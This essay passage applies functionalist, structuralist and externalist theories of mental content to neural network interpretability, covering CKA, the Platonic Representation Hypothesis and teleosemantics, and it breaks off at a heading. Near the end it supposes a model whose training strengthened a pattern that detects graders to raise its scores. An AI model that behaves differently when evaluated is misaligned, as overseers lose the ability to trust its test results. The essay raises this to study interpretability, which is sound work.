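Functionalists often concluded from multiple realisability that psychologists could ignore the brain, just as a programmer can usually ignore the hardware. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, reject this inference. They accept that if mental states have many realisers, then kinds of mental state are not identical to kinds of brain state, but they deny that researchers must therefore study the mind without studying its implementation.

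People can play chess with wooden pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a computer, so no physical property makes something a pawn. Someone who already knows the rules learns nothing about strategy from the shapes of the pieces. But someone trying to work out the rules by watching a game could learn a lot from them. The pieces in the front row all look alike, which suggests that they move in the same way.

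Researchers who study the inside of language models are like someone watching chess without knowing the rules. A recurring activation pattern is evidence that the same role recurs, even if other patterns could have filled that role, but this evidence can mislead. If a player replaces a missing pawn with a coin, an observer who goes by appearance will take the coin for a new kind of piece until they see how it moves.

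McGrath and Russin also use artificial networks to argue against Bechtel and Mundale. If a network performs a function of the human prefrontal cortex, one could preserve the match between mind and brain by saying that the network has a prefrontal cortex too. But then "prefrontal cortex" would name a functional role that can have many realisers, as Putnam argued.

They describe deep neural networks as the most plausible artificial realisations so far of human psychological capacities such as speech recognition and language processing. They add that proving this for any particular network would take further work. They also note that networks can predict the responses of human brains in several domains, which supports the view that the two perform similar functions. But it may also mean that the two are organised in similar ways, which would make the networks weaker examples of relevantly different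 realisers.

### Holism

In the quotation machine, states A and B are each defined partly by their link to the other. Mental states have many more links. Believing that it is raining makes you take an umbrella only if you also want to stay dry and believe that umbrellas keep rain off. If a state's role includes its links to every other state, a difference anywhere changes every role. Two people could then share one belief only if they shared all their beliefs, and if a model picked up one new fact in a conversation, the content of all its representations would change. Fodor, by then a critic of this kind of theory, and Ernest Lepore pressed this problem in their 1992 book *Holism*.

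Functionalists can reply that a role consists of what a state *would* do in various circumstances. Putnam's table lists what state B leads to for each input, so a new input does not change the table. Similarly, a language model's fixed weights determine what an activation vector would lead to when combined with any other activations. On this view, a vector's role cannot change from one turn to the next.

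This makes constancy too easy. The word "gift" has a constant profile in this sense too, but a reader still has to know whether the text is in English or German. The neuron with the value 4 always leads to a closing mark in English and never in French. To know what it represents in a particular sentence, we have to consider its effects in that context, and these vary. So functionalists need to say which effects matter.

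### Choosing the links that matter

For some concepts, it seems easy to say which inferences fix the meaning. Anyone who has the concept of *and* will infer "it is raining" from "it is raining and it is cold". It is harder for *Paris*. Most people would infer that a visitor to Paris is in the capital of France, but someone who thinks the government has moved to Lyon may not, and they can still think about Paris. W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that there is no principled line between inferences that belong to a word's meaning and inferences that only reflect what people believe.

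David Lewis took the important links from common sense. On his account, we collect the things that everybody knows about pain or belief, and a state counts as pain if it fits most of them. No single link is essential, so a representation of Paris could lose its link to the government of France and still be about Paris. The account is somewhat vague about how many links it can lose.

Others leave the choice to scientific psychology, so the links that matter are the ones in its laws. Putnam hoped that psychologists would find laws that apply to many species and define each mental state. He later doubted that a mental state could be identified with a computational state at all, and argued that systems in different computational states could share a mental state.

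Any of these choices might seem circular, since we define belief partly by its links to desire and desire partly by its links to belief. Lewis showed in 1972 how to avoid this by defining all the states at once. For the quotation machine, the definition would be:

*X represents that a quotation is open if and only if there is another state Y such that a quotation mark moves the machine from Y to X and from X to Y, and the end of the text produces a closing mark in X and nothing in Y.*

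The part after "if and only if" does not mention representing or open quotations, so the definition is not circular. The method requires describing inputs and outputs without mentioning the states being defined. Putnam assumed that the sense organs and motor organs had been specified in advance. For a language model, the inputs and outputs are pieces of text, which are easy to identify.

A different circularity can arise when researchers choose the links themselves. Fodor acknowledged a similar problem in his account of the sciences, where a kind is whatever appears in a law, and what counts as a law depends on what counts as a kind. He did not know how to avoid this circularity, but it does little harm as long as the proposed laws make predictions that could turn out to be false.

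Suppose a researcher thinks a pattern represents a sentence as true. Before looking at new contexts, they could write down the links they expect. Evidence for the sentence should activate the pattern. Together with "if this sentence is true, so is that one", the pattern should lead the model to infer the second sentence. It should also lead the model to assert the first sentence when the model is trying to answer honestly. The researcher might leave out the pattern's effects on tone or length, which have no obvious connection with truth.

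If a user then asks the model to play a liar and the pattern no longer leads to assertion, this does not refute the claim, because the model is not trying to answer honestly. But the researcher needs evidence of this other than the missing assertion, such as the user's instruction. Otherwise they could explain away every failure by saying the model was not being honest.

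## The view that relations among activation patterns fix meaning

Functionalists have to choose which of a state's many relations matter to its content. On a structural view, the relations that matter are similarities to the network's other states. A pattern represents cats because it lies close to the pattern for dogs, further from the pattern for cars, and at specific distances from everything else the network represents. The numbers in the pattern don't matter in themselves, because different numbers can preserve the same distances, just as turning a map doesn't change the distances between the cities on it.

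### State-space semantics

The philosopher Paul Churchland defended such a view in the 1980s. He treated a layer of a network as a space with one dimension per unit, and held that the closer two activation patterns are in this space, the more similar their meanings. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, point out that this view would explain several findings in psychology. People largely agree about which things are similar, they recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one, and they find some members of a category more typical than others.

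In *Holism*, Fodor and Lepore objected by asking when two people have the same state space. Two spaces seem to be the same only if their dimensions stand for the same things. But deciding whether two dimensions stand for the same thing is the kind of problem a theory of content was supposed to solve. For example, if one layer of an artificial network has three units and another has ten, there may be no unit in the second that corresponds to a given unit in the first, so we cannot compare their activation vectors number by number.

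*Representational similarity analysis* (2008) describes a similar difficulty in neuroscience, which is how to match the units of a computer model to the channels of brain recordings, such as single cells or small volumes in a scan.

### Comparing distances

Laakso and Cottrell accept that on Churchland's view the meaning of each representation depends on its relations to the others. They deny that this makes two networks impossible to compare. Their solution is to measure distances within each network and then compare the distances. Suppose two networks produce these activation vectors:

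| Input | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 4) | (−4, 1) |
| Dog | (3, 4) | (−4, 3) |
| Car | (5, 7) | (−7, 5) |

The second network's vectors are the first's after a quarter turn, which takes (x, y) to (−y, x). Every coordinate has changed. In the first network, the distance from cat to dog is

√((3 − 1)² + (4 − 4)²) = 2

and in the second it is

√((−4 + 4)² + (3 − 1)²) = 2

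The distance from cat to car is 5 in both networks, and the distance from dog to car is √13, or about 3.6. A probe made for the first network would give wrong results in the second, because the cat vector's projection onto (0.6, 0.8) is 3.8 before the rotation and −1.6 after it. On the structural view, the two networks still represent the three things in the same way.

Distances between points also stay the same if we reflect all the points across a line or add the same vector to each. Researchers have reported that concept vectors in language models shift with context. If they all shifted by the same vector, the distances between them would not change, so on this view their contents would not change either.

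### The colour experiment

Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples in four formats, which they likened to the sensory systems of different species. Three formats encoded the intensity of light at various wavelengths, as 12 decimals, 96 binary digits or a series of bell-shaped bumps. The fourth encoded only the sample's number in a list ordered by colour, so it still contained some information about the categories.

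The researchers trained five networks per format, each with a middle layer of three units and different random starting weights. After training, they recorded the middle layer's activations for every sample and measured the distance between every pair of activation patterns. For m samples, this gives m(m − 1)/2 distances, or 196,251 here. They then correlated one network's list of distances with another's. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two lists rise and fall exactly in step, even if all the distances in one network are larger.

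Correlations between networks trained on the same format were above 0.87. Correlations between networks trained on different formats were above 0.8 among the three formats that encoded light intensity, and somewhat lower when one network had learned from list numbers.

A second experiment varied the number of middle units from one to ten. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. Among the others, the distances between activation patterns had an average correlation of 0.934 across networks of different sizes, both for those trained on light intensities and for those trained on list numbers. These distances correlated much less with the distances between the raw inputs (0.232 and 0.333 on average), so the networks had not simply copied the structure of their inputs.

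These results answer the worry about different numbers of units, but they are weaker evidence that networks with different "senses" represent the world alike. Distances among the decimal inputs already correlated at nearly 1 with distances among the bump inputs, and at about 0.6 with distances among the binary ones. But the list numbers were in a very different format, and in the second experiment networks trained on them correlated at only about 0.3 with networks trained on light intensities. Laakso and Cottrell think the most likely reason is that these networks were trained less than those in the first experiment.

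All the networks also learned the same five labels. Any two networks that put the reds close together and far from the greens will correlate fairly well, however each arranges the five groups. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the shared labels rather than from detailed structure that the networks discovered independently.

### When relations fail to identify a content

Laakso and Cottrell knew which colour sample had produced each point. Suppose we lose the labels for the cat, the dog and the car. The three distances between the points are all different, so anyone who knows what distances to expect can restore the labels. The two closest points are the cat and the dog, so the third is the car, and the dog is whichever of the pair is nearer to the car.

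This does not work for an equilateral triangle. There are six ways to attach the three labels to its points, and the distances between labels are the same in all of them. If relations alone fixed content, nothing would determine which point is the cat.

With only two points, the relations are always symmetrical, since A is as far from B as B is from A. This could be a problem for truth and falsehood. Suppose true statements score about 5 along some direction and false ones about −5, and a change of context reverses all the signs. The change is a reflection, so every distance between statements stays the same and, on the structuralist view, the statements seem to keep their contents. But if later layers still treat a high score as true, the network will now classify as false the statements it used to classify as true, and a functionalist would say that the contents have changed. A structuralist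 could agree if other patterns, such as those for "yes" and "no", stayed where they were, because the statements' distances to those patterns would have changed.

Whether relations can identify contents in practice depends on how symmetrical the relations in real networks are. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, measured this. The study defines the ambiguity of a representation R as the conditional entropy H(I|R), where I stands for the possible interpretations. For a given representation, this is

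H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each interpretation. A corner of the equilateral triangle could be any of three things with equal probability, so its ambiguity is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the relations left only one possible interpretation, it would be 0.

Lässig trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each network had ten output neurons, one per digit, with 50 incoming weights each. Lässig then shuffled the output neurons and tried to work out which digit each one stood for, using only the similarities between their weights. To do this, Lässig made a reference table by averaging the similarities in five networks whose neurons were in a known order. For each of ten other networks, a program tried all 3,628,800 possible orders of the neurons and chose the one that best fitted the table.

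This procedure identified every neuron correctly in networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons during training. It identified only 38% in networks trained without dropout and 12% in untrained networks. Guessing would identify 10%. The two kinds of trained network recognised digits almost equally well, so networks with similar performance can differ greatly in how well relations identify their content. In the networks trained without dropout, many wrong orders fitted the reference nearly as well as the right one, just as the corners of an almost equilateral triangle are hard to tell apart by the distances between them.

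Lässig also repeated the test on smaller sets of neurons from the dropout networks. With two neurons, accuracy was exactly 50%, the same as guessing, and the advantage over guessing grew with each neuron added. In a separate test, a trained decoder was much worse at identifying the target neuron when it received only that neuron's similarities to the other nine than when it also received the similarities among those nine.

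However, the method needed a reference, which came from networks whose neurons already had labels. Without it, the similarities might show that a neuron has a distinctive place among the ten, but not that this place belongs to the digit 7. Lässig considers the objection that such a method is an external decoder, like the software that turns a string of bits into a picture, and replies that the method discovers a structure that recurs even in networks with different hidden layers, whereas a picture format is an arbitrary convention. This is a good reason to treat relations as a reliable sign of content in networks like these. But a reliable sign of content need not be what fixes it, so the reply does not show that the relations give the neurons their content.

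The study also used connection weights, which stay fixed during a conversation. Anyone using relations among activations to fix meaning would have to check that those relations stay the same across contexts. One way would be to put the same reference sentences into two different conversations and compare the distances among their activation vectors.

### A similarity score for large networks

For large networks, many researchers compare relations using centred kernel alignment (CKA). The first step is to make a table K for each network, in which the entry for two inputs is the result of multiplying the matching numbers in their activation vectors and adding up. The next step centres the table:

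K̄ = HKH, where H = I − **11**<sup>T</sup>/m

Here I is the identity matrix, **1** is a column of m ones, and m is the number of inputs. Centring has the same effect as subtracting the average activation vector from every vector at the start. The score for networks A and B is then

CKA = ⟨K̄<sub>A</sub>, K̄<sub>B</sub>⟩ / (‖K̄<sub>A</sub>‖ ‖K̄<sub>B</sub>‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables. Each term in the denominator is the square root of the sum of one table's squared entries. Dividing by these terms keeps the score between 0 and 1.

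In the first network above, the average of the cat, dog and car vectors is (3, 5). Subtracting it leaves (−2, −1), (0, −1) and (2, 2), which give this centred table:

| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cat** | 5 | 1 | −6 |
| **Dog** | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| **Car** | −6 | −2 | 8 |

The squares of the entries add up to 172. The rotated network has the same table, so its CKA with the first network is 172/172 = 1. A third network swaps the first network's positions for dogs and cars. Its CKA with the first network is 25/172, or about 0.15. If the triangle had been equilateral, the score would still be 1 after the swap.

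Another common measure is the overlap between nearest neighbours. If three of an input's ten nearest neighbours in one network are also among its ten nearest in the other, the overlap for that input is 0.3. The score is the average overlap over all inputs.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the two measures test for different amounts of shared structure. Suppose the distances in a second network are the square roots of those in the first, so that 2, 3.6 and 5 become about 1.4, 1.9 and 2.2. Every input keeps its nearest neighbours, but CKA may fall. Anyone who holds that relations fix meaning therefore has to say whether the exact proportions between distances matter or only which inputs are nearer than others.

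### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on the same relations among activation patterns, even when their designs and kinds of training data differ. In a comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks shared more nearest neighbours with one another than the weaker ones did.

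The researchers then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, then checked whether pictures that were neighbours in the vision model had captions that were neighbours in the language model. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to share more neighbours with the vision models.

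Huh and colleagues suggested that both kinds of model are converging on the same statistical model of the world that produces the pictures and the text. Part of their explanation is that the more tasks a model learns, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. They acknowledged that representations based on different senses may never converge completely, since touch can reveal an object's shape but not its colour.

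They also described an earlier experiment in which Moschella and colleagues used similarities to connect two models, so that the half of one that encodes English text could work with the half of the other that decodes into French. The decoding half received the relations as its input and still worked well. Relations therefore played a more active part here than in a correlation between two sets of distances, which could exist without either network using it.

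### How much convergence survives correction for chance

Raw CKA scores can mislead. In the small example, there are six ways to pair the three points in the first network with the three in its rotated copy. The correct pairing has a CKA of 1, but the average over all six is 0.57, so a score of 0.57 would be no evidence that two such networks agree.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that chance agreement of this kind explains much of the apparent convergence. The CKA expected by chance rises with the ratio of activation dimensions to inputs, and larger models usually have more dimensions. The nearest-neighbour overlap expected by chance does not depend on the number of dimensions. It is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n inputs, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

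A second problem is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so their highest score tends to be higher even if the models have nothing in common.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model many times, so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and found the highest score again after each shuffle. They set a threshold t that at most about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. For a measure whose maximum is 1, the calibrated score is

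(observed score − t) / (1 − t)

or 0 if the observed score is below the threshold. An observed score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between a pair's CKA and its language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by nearest neighbours instead. Exact distances did not match across models, even between close neighbours. The researchers conclude that more capable models are increasingly similar in which items they place near each other, but they find little evidence that the models' overall geometries match.

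Shi and colleagues reply that the correction may itself have removed a real trend. The threshold for the highest score depends mostly on the layers with the highest chance level, and that level can grow with model size faster than the score does. They measured how closely CKA followed model size in four families of language models, where 1 means that it always rises with size and −1 that it always falls:

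| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they used a middle or final layer chosen in advance, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of the families. They conclude that convergence of the overall geometry is still an open question. This seems right, especially as they had only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few to rule out chance.

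The trend for nearest neighbours may also be less secure than it looks. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activation values before comparing models. With clipping, the trend in the middle layers of BLOOMZ was 0.84, but it was −0.92 when Shi and colleagues only scaled the vectors to length one.

Vision and language models also share few neighbours in absolute terms. With 256 pictures, the median overlap among the ten nearest neighbours was 0.091, compared with about 0.039 expected by chance. With 16,384 pictures, it was 0.0085, still well above the 0.0006 or so expected by chance, but more than 99% of the neighbours were different. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this fall to the finer comparison that a larger collection allows. The nearest neighbours of a picture of a spaniel may be any animals in a small collection, but may all be spaniels in a large one.

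As the collection grew, overlap hardly fell between copies of one language model trained from different random starts. On the structural view, two such copies could share fairly specific contents, while a vision model and a language model would share only broad ones.

### Shared data or a shared world

Critics object that models may converge because people made all their training data. People photograph what interests them and write about many of the same things, so networks trained on these photographs and texts may be converging on a human point of view. A network trained only on protein structures or simulated galaxies might arrange its representations quite differently. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also points out that a representation depends on both the trained model and the inputs used for the comparison, so the models alone are unlikely to explain the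 alignment fully.

The best reply is that a shared source of data does not explain why pixels and words lead to similar relations. Some of the vision models had learned from images alone, and the language models from text alone. People's interests may explain why there are so many pictures of cats, but not why cats look more like dogs than like cars. More plausibly, much of the similarity, both in the pictures and in what people write, comes from the animals themselves. Huh and colleagues also cite Lenc and Vedaldi, who used a simple layer to connect part of a network trained on one set of photographs to part of a network trained on another, and found that the combined network still performed well.

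Huh and colleagues add that networks resemble brains, which did not learn from the internet. This is weaker support than it might seem, because in a study they cite, training data had a large effect on how well networks matched brains. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues also show how similarity scores could lead researchers comparing deep networks with primate vision to wrong conclusions about mechanism.

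The reply makes it likely that models pick up some real structure in the world at the scale that people photograph and describe. It does not show that a system trained on very different data would find the same structure. Someone who relies on relations among activation patterns to interpret a model should therefore recheck them if its developers start training it on a new kind of data.

Landau and Keren argue that even perfect agreement between networks on measures such as CKA would not settle questions about content such as Fodor's problem of the horse in poor light. Two networks could both place the horse among the dogs, at exactly the same distances from everything else, whether or not they were making a mistake. Determining whether they were mistaken requires knowing something besides the distances, such as how the networks use the representation or what it refers to in the outside world.

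## The view that meaning depends on the world, history or use

Two networks could have the same activations, the same internal causes and effects, and the same distances among all their activation patterns. Externalists hold that their representations could still differ in content if the networks had different surroundings, histories or users. If externalists are right, even a constant realiser does not fix content.

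### Twin Earth and arthritis

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, distinguishes a word's *extension*, the set of things it is true of, from the concept people associate with it. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension if every animal with one organ has the other, but they express different concepts. Many philosophers had assumed that the concept in a speaker's mind settles the extension. Putnam argues against this as follows:

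1. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and rain is not H<sub>2</sub>O but a different compound, XYZ. People there call it "water", and it looks and tastes like ours.
2. In 1750, nobody on either planet knows the chemistry. Oscar<sub>1</sub> on Earth and Oscar<sub>2</sub> on Twin Earth have exactly the same thoughts, feelings and inner speech.
3. Oscar<sub>1</sub>'s word "water" is true of H<sub>2</sub>O, and Oscar<sub>2</sub>'s is true of XYZ.
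4. So a speaker's psychological state does not settle what the word is true of.

One could reject step 3 and say that in 1750 "water" was true of any liquid that looked and tasted right. Putnam replies that when we explain "water" by pointing to a sample, we intend the word to cover whatever is the same liquid as the sample, and finding out what that includes may take much research. If someone had brought XYZ to Earth in 1750, people would have called it "water" and been wrong. Chemists would later have discovered the mistake without changing the word's meaning.

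Another objection is that human bodies are mostly water, so Oscar<sub>2</sub> can't be an exact copy of Oscar<sub>1</sub>. Putnam's example of elms and beeches avoids this problem. He cannot tell an elm from a beech, and his concepts of the two are the same, yet his word "elm" is true only of elms. On a planet where people had swapped the two words, his molecule-for-molecule duplicate would mean beech by "elm".

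Burge's *Individualism and the Mental* extends the argument from words to beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* describes a patient, Bert, who has many true beliefs about arthritis but also believes, falsely, that he has it in his thigh, until his doctor tells him he does not. According to *Foundations of Mind*, a review of Burge's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the patient gives up this belief when he learns that arthritis affects only the joints, and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. This suggests that he had meant by "arthritis" what doctors mean by it.

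Burge then imagines the same man in a community that also uses "arthritis" for pains like the one in his thigh. McKinsey points out that the man is internally the same in both situations until the doctor corrects him. But in the second community, his beliefs seem to be about a wider class of ailments, not about arthritis.

| Case | The same inside the thinker | Different outside | Difference in content |
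|---|---|---|---|
| Twin Earth | Thoughts, feelings and inner speech | The liquid in the lakes | "Water" is true of XYZ |
| Elm and beech | Everything, down to the molecules | Which tree other speakers call "elm" | "Elm" is true of beeches |
| Arthritis | Body and behaviour, until the doctor's correction | How the community uses "arthritis" | The belief is about a wider class of ailments |

Developers routinely run exact copies of one language model, whereas exact copies of people exist only in science fiction. Suppose two companies each use a copy as an assistant, and each tells it to close account 7. The weights and the text are the same, so the activations should be the same too. But account 7 belongs to Ana at one company and Ben at the other, so the assistants' plans are about different accounts. Recording every activation in the network would not reveal this difference, although looking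 at the whole activation vector did make the content of the neuron in the earlier example clear.

What counts as a duplicate may be less clear for AI systems than for people. Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, ask whether a database that an AI system regularly consults is inside or outside the system. If the companies' databases are parts of the assistants, the two assistants are not duplicates. Either way, someone who monitors only the network cannot tell whose account is at risk.

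### How a representation can be wrong

Twin Earth shows that surroundings matter but not how they give a state its content. One simple proposal is that a state represents whatever it carries information about. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, report Fred Dretske's strict definition, on which a state carries the information that p only if the probability of p, given the state and suitable background conditions, is 1. Fodor's example of a horse mistaken for a dog in poor light raises a problem for this definition. If such a horse also activated a network's pattern for dogs, the pattern would carry only the information that there is a dog or a badly lit horse, so it could never be wrong.

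Dretske allowed for error by adding a learning period. A state represents that p if it carried the information that p while the system was learning to use it, so it can later occur without p and be mistaken. It is hard to say when a child finishes learning what dogs are, but a network's training has a definite end. But training data are messy. If the pattern was active for 1,000 training pictures and 990 of them showed dogs, the probability of a dog given the pattern was 0.99, so on the strict definition the pattern never carried the information that a dog was present. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 would require a reason for choosing that number.

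Ruth Millikan's theory appeals to functions instead. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping helped ancestral animals to survive, and it keeps this function even when it stops beating. Its thumping sound did not help, so making that sound is not one of its functions. Similarly, if activity in the brains of ancestral frogs helped them to catch flies by carrying information about flies, the same activity in a frog today represents a fly even when a pellet sets it off, though the frog's brain has then failed to do what it is supposed to do. However, flies were also food and small dark moving things, and philosophers still disagree about which of these the frog represents.

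Theories that explain content by functions of this kind are called teleosemantic. According to Landau and Keren, Nicholas Shea's version allows functions to arise from learning and design as well as evolution, provided a state reliably helps guide successful behaviour. This version can apply to systems that never evolved.

### Swampman and the history of a network

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being who walks and talks like anyone else. Swampman has no history of evolution or learning, so on a theory that requires one, his brain states represent nothing. Many philosophers take this to refute the theory, but Davidson accepted that Swampman would have no thoughts. Landau and Keren describe Shea's position as a compromise, on which Swampman has no settled contents at first but acquires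 them as he interacts with his environment and learns from the results.

Training takes the place of evolution in a neural network. It repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions, and tends to keep or strengthen patterns that help. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this meets the requirement that representations come from a process of selection. But training usually changes one network step by step instead of selecting among many that reproduce. The comparison with natural selection is therefore loose, and Shea's broader account of functions seems a better fit.

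It is less clear what training selects a pattern *for*. A language model first learns to predict text, and a pattern that is active in passages about horses helps it predict what people write about horses. The pattern's function might be to track horses, or only to track the word "horse" and the words that usually appear near it. Suppose many people write that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The first stage of training rewards a model for completing their sentences with "Sydney". If developers later train the model to give accurate answers, the same completion counts as a failure. The content of the patterns behind that completion may therefore depend on which stage of training we consider.

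Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, raises a problem like Swampman for theories on which only chatbots trained with human feedback can refer to things in the world. Suppose this training leaves a model unchanged because it was already as good as possible. On these theories, the model would then be able to refer, but an identical model that had skipped the training would not. Søgaard adds that people constantly copy and back up language models, so some copies would understand language and others would not.

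Copying is not a serious problem for Millikan, since copies can inherit functions as offspring do. Identical objects can also differ because of their histories, which is why a perfect forgery of a banknote is not legal tender. But the distinction would be of little use to a safety researcher, because the two models would behave identically in the same situation.

### Training history or present use

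*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that what people use a system for is a better guide to what its parts represent than how training shaped them. A system has a *deployment function* if people design, deploy or use it for some purpose. A chatbot can have the function of answering factual questions even if training rewarded it only for predicting text. A component's function is then whatever it does to contribute to that purpose.

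A component can have a function even if the people who make or use it don't know how it works. Roman concrete is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know about these plates, but the paper argues that forming them was still the minerals' function because it helped the concrete do its job.

Suppose a network has a pattern that is active for X-rays showing a chest drain, a tube used to treat a collapsed lung. Training reinforced the pattern because it helped the network label collapsed lungs. One hospital uses the network to find collapsed lungs, and another uses it to count drains. Both give it an X-ray of a patient who still has a drain but whose lung has recovered. If training history fixes the content, the pattern represents a collapsed lung and is wrong in both hospitals. If present use fixes it, the pattern is wrong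 in the first hospital and right in the second, although every activation is the same in both.

Even in the first hospital, the definition doesn't fully settle what the pattern represents. The pattern might help by tracking collapsed lungs, or by tracking the drains that usually accompany them. If it tracks drains, it makes no mistake. Training history doesn't settle the question either, because training reinforced the pattern for tracking both.

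The argument for present use is that interpretability researchers mostly want to explain how well a model does what people now use it for, and to predict when it will fail. This is persuasive for the X-ray network, but less so for a model with aims that nobody intended. Suppose training strengthened a pattern that is active when someone is grading the model, because the pattern helped the model get high scores. Nobody deploys a model to detect graders, so the pattern may have no deployment function. A safety team would still want to know what it represents, and its training history gives an answer.

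### Mistakes as a test for interpretability

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue about interpretability research, argues that most current methods cannot tell whether a network has made a mistake or its representation has a broader meaning. Suppose a pattern is active for 100 pictures, of which 90 show horses and 10 show cows at night. The label "horse" fits 90 of them, and "horse or cow at night" fits all of them. A researcher who chooses the label that best fits the activations will choose the second and conclude that the network has made no mistakes. They may also think the pattern has two unrelated meanings when it has one meaning and is sometimes active by mistake.

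The dialogue suggests asking what training optimised the pattern to do. A reader's comment on it proposes looking at what the network predicts. If the network is shown a cow at night and predicts that a torch would reveal a horse, then it misrepresented the cow as a horse. If it assigns equal probability to brown fur and to black and white patches, "horse or cow at night" may accurately describe the pattern.

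The reader's test is easier to carry out because it doesn't require the history of every pattern, and it would also work for a network that came about by accident. It does require knowing what the predictions are about, which is fairly easy when the network produces a picture we can look at, but harder when the prediction is itself an activation pattern several layers from the output. An interpretability method should ideally identify at least some cases in which a pattern is present and the network is wrong. Otherwise we have no reason to say that the pattern means "horse" rather than the whole list of things that set it off.

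### Externalism without the human parts

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, argue that much interpretability research looks for content in the wrong place. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that gives a mortgage applicant called Lucie a credit score of 550. When a simple program tests whether a number is prime by trying every possible divisor, its steps explain why its output is about primes. SmartCredit's weights don't similarly explain why 550 is about Lucie's creditworthiness. Cappelen and Dever suggest that looking for such an explanation in the weights is like studying the threads in a dollar bill to find out what makes it valuable, when its value comes from how people use it.

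The comparison with banknotes is good, but it leaves more for interpretability to do than its proponents suggest. Shopkeepers check the threads in banknotes because the threads reliably indicate that a note is genuine, even though they don't make it valuable. Activation patterns could similarly be a reliable sign of a representation's content without fixing it. But if the central bank withdraws a note, the note loses its value while its threads stay the same, so the threads no longer show that it is valuable. Anyone relying on activation patterns would likewise need to track changes outside the network.

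Cappelen and Dever do not think existing externalist theories apply to AI as they stand, because philosophers developed them for humans. One might say that a person's visual experience represents a snake because humans evolved among dangerous snakes, but an AI system has no such ancestors. AI systems also have designers with thoughts of their own, often handle only a narrow range of concepts, and can merge with other programs in ways that make it unclear which system has the content.

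Their solution is to remove the human-specific details from these theories and keep a more general pattern. If they removed everything except the claim that content depends on some relation to the environment, we could not use the theory to work out what 550 means. To decide what to keep, they ask what we want content for, and favour the theory that would give interpreters the most knowledge. This seems reasonable for a credit score, which exists to inform a bank, but it is harder to apply to a state that nobody built to inform anyone, such as the pattern that detects graders.

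In their later paper, Cappelen and Dever suggest that AI systems might have contents that match no human concept. Suppose a system searches medical, weather and traffic records to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It might identify a factor that fits none of our categories, such as disease or violence. A system that speaks fluent English could still have such alien contents, because it could be using our words to express something else.

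They propose dealing with this either by finding a human concept that is close enough or by learning the system's concept. We could introduce the word "gloobish" for whatever the system detects when its red light flashes, but the word alone would not tell us what that is. They also accept that not just anything can give a state content. Someone who claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing, because of where its quartz crystals are, has to explain why the crystals could make it mean that.

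If alien contents exist, a constant realiser could make them easier to overlook. Researchers might find a reliably recurring pattern, give it the nearest human label, and notice no problem until they meet a case in which the AI's concept differs from the human one.

### One state with several contents

The X-ray pattern could represent a drain or a collapsed lung, depending on what people wanted from it. Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, argue that this dependence on people's purposes is normal in neuroscience. Their simplest example has two neurons that respond to two features of the world, X and Y:

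n<sub>1</sub> = ½X + ½Y

n<sub>2</sub> = ½X − ½Y

If X is 6 and Y is 2, the neurons have the values 4 and 2. Neither value alone determines X or Y, but their sum is X and their difference is Y, so the pair carries information about both.

They find the same arrangement in a 2013 experiment by Valerio Mante and colleagues, in which monkeys watched moving red and green dots. A cue told the monkeys whether to report the dots' main direction or main colour. The same population of neurons in the prefrontal cortex carried information about both features, whichever one the monkeys had to report.

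Hacohen and Vishne then argue that representing X means representing only X. If a state represents red, it is wrong whenever it occurs without red, whatever else is present. One state can represent both colour and motion only relative to different things, just as a person can have different legal spouses under the laws of two countries. A state may naturally have two functions, but nothing in nature determines which one we should consider and which we should ignore. Researchers make that choice when they decide what to explain, so their purposes partly determine the content. The argument applies only to the representations that neuroscientists describe, and leaves open whether thoughts have content of their own.

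The two neurons don't seem to require this conclusion. Their sum and their difference correspond to different directions, and later neurons could respond to one and not the other. If the realiser is the position along a direction, there are two realisers with one content each. Researchers would then choose which content to study according to their purpose, but both would be present whichever they chose. The argument is stronger for the X-ray pattern, where a single direction tracks both drains and collapsed lungs. If later layers get all their information about either from this direction, they cannot respond to the two separately, so something outside the network may have to determine what the pattern represents.

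### Narrow content

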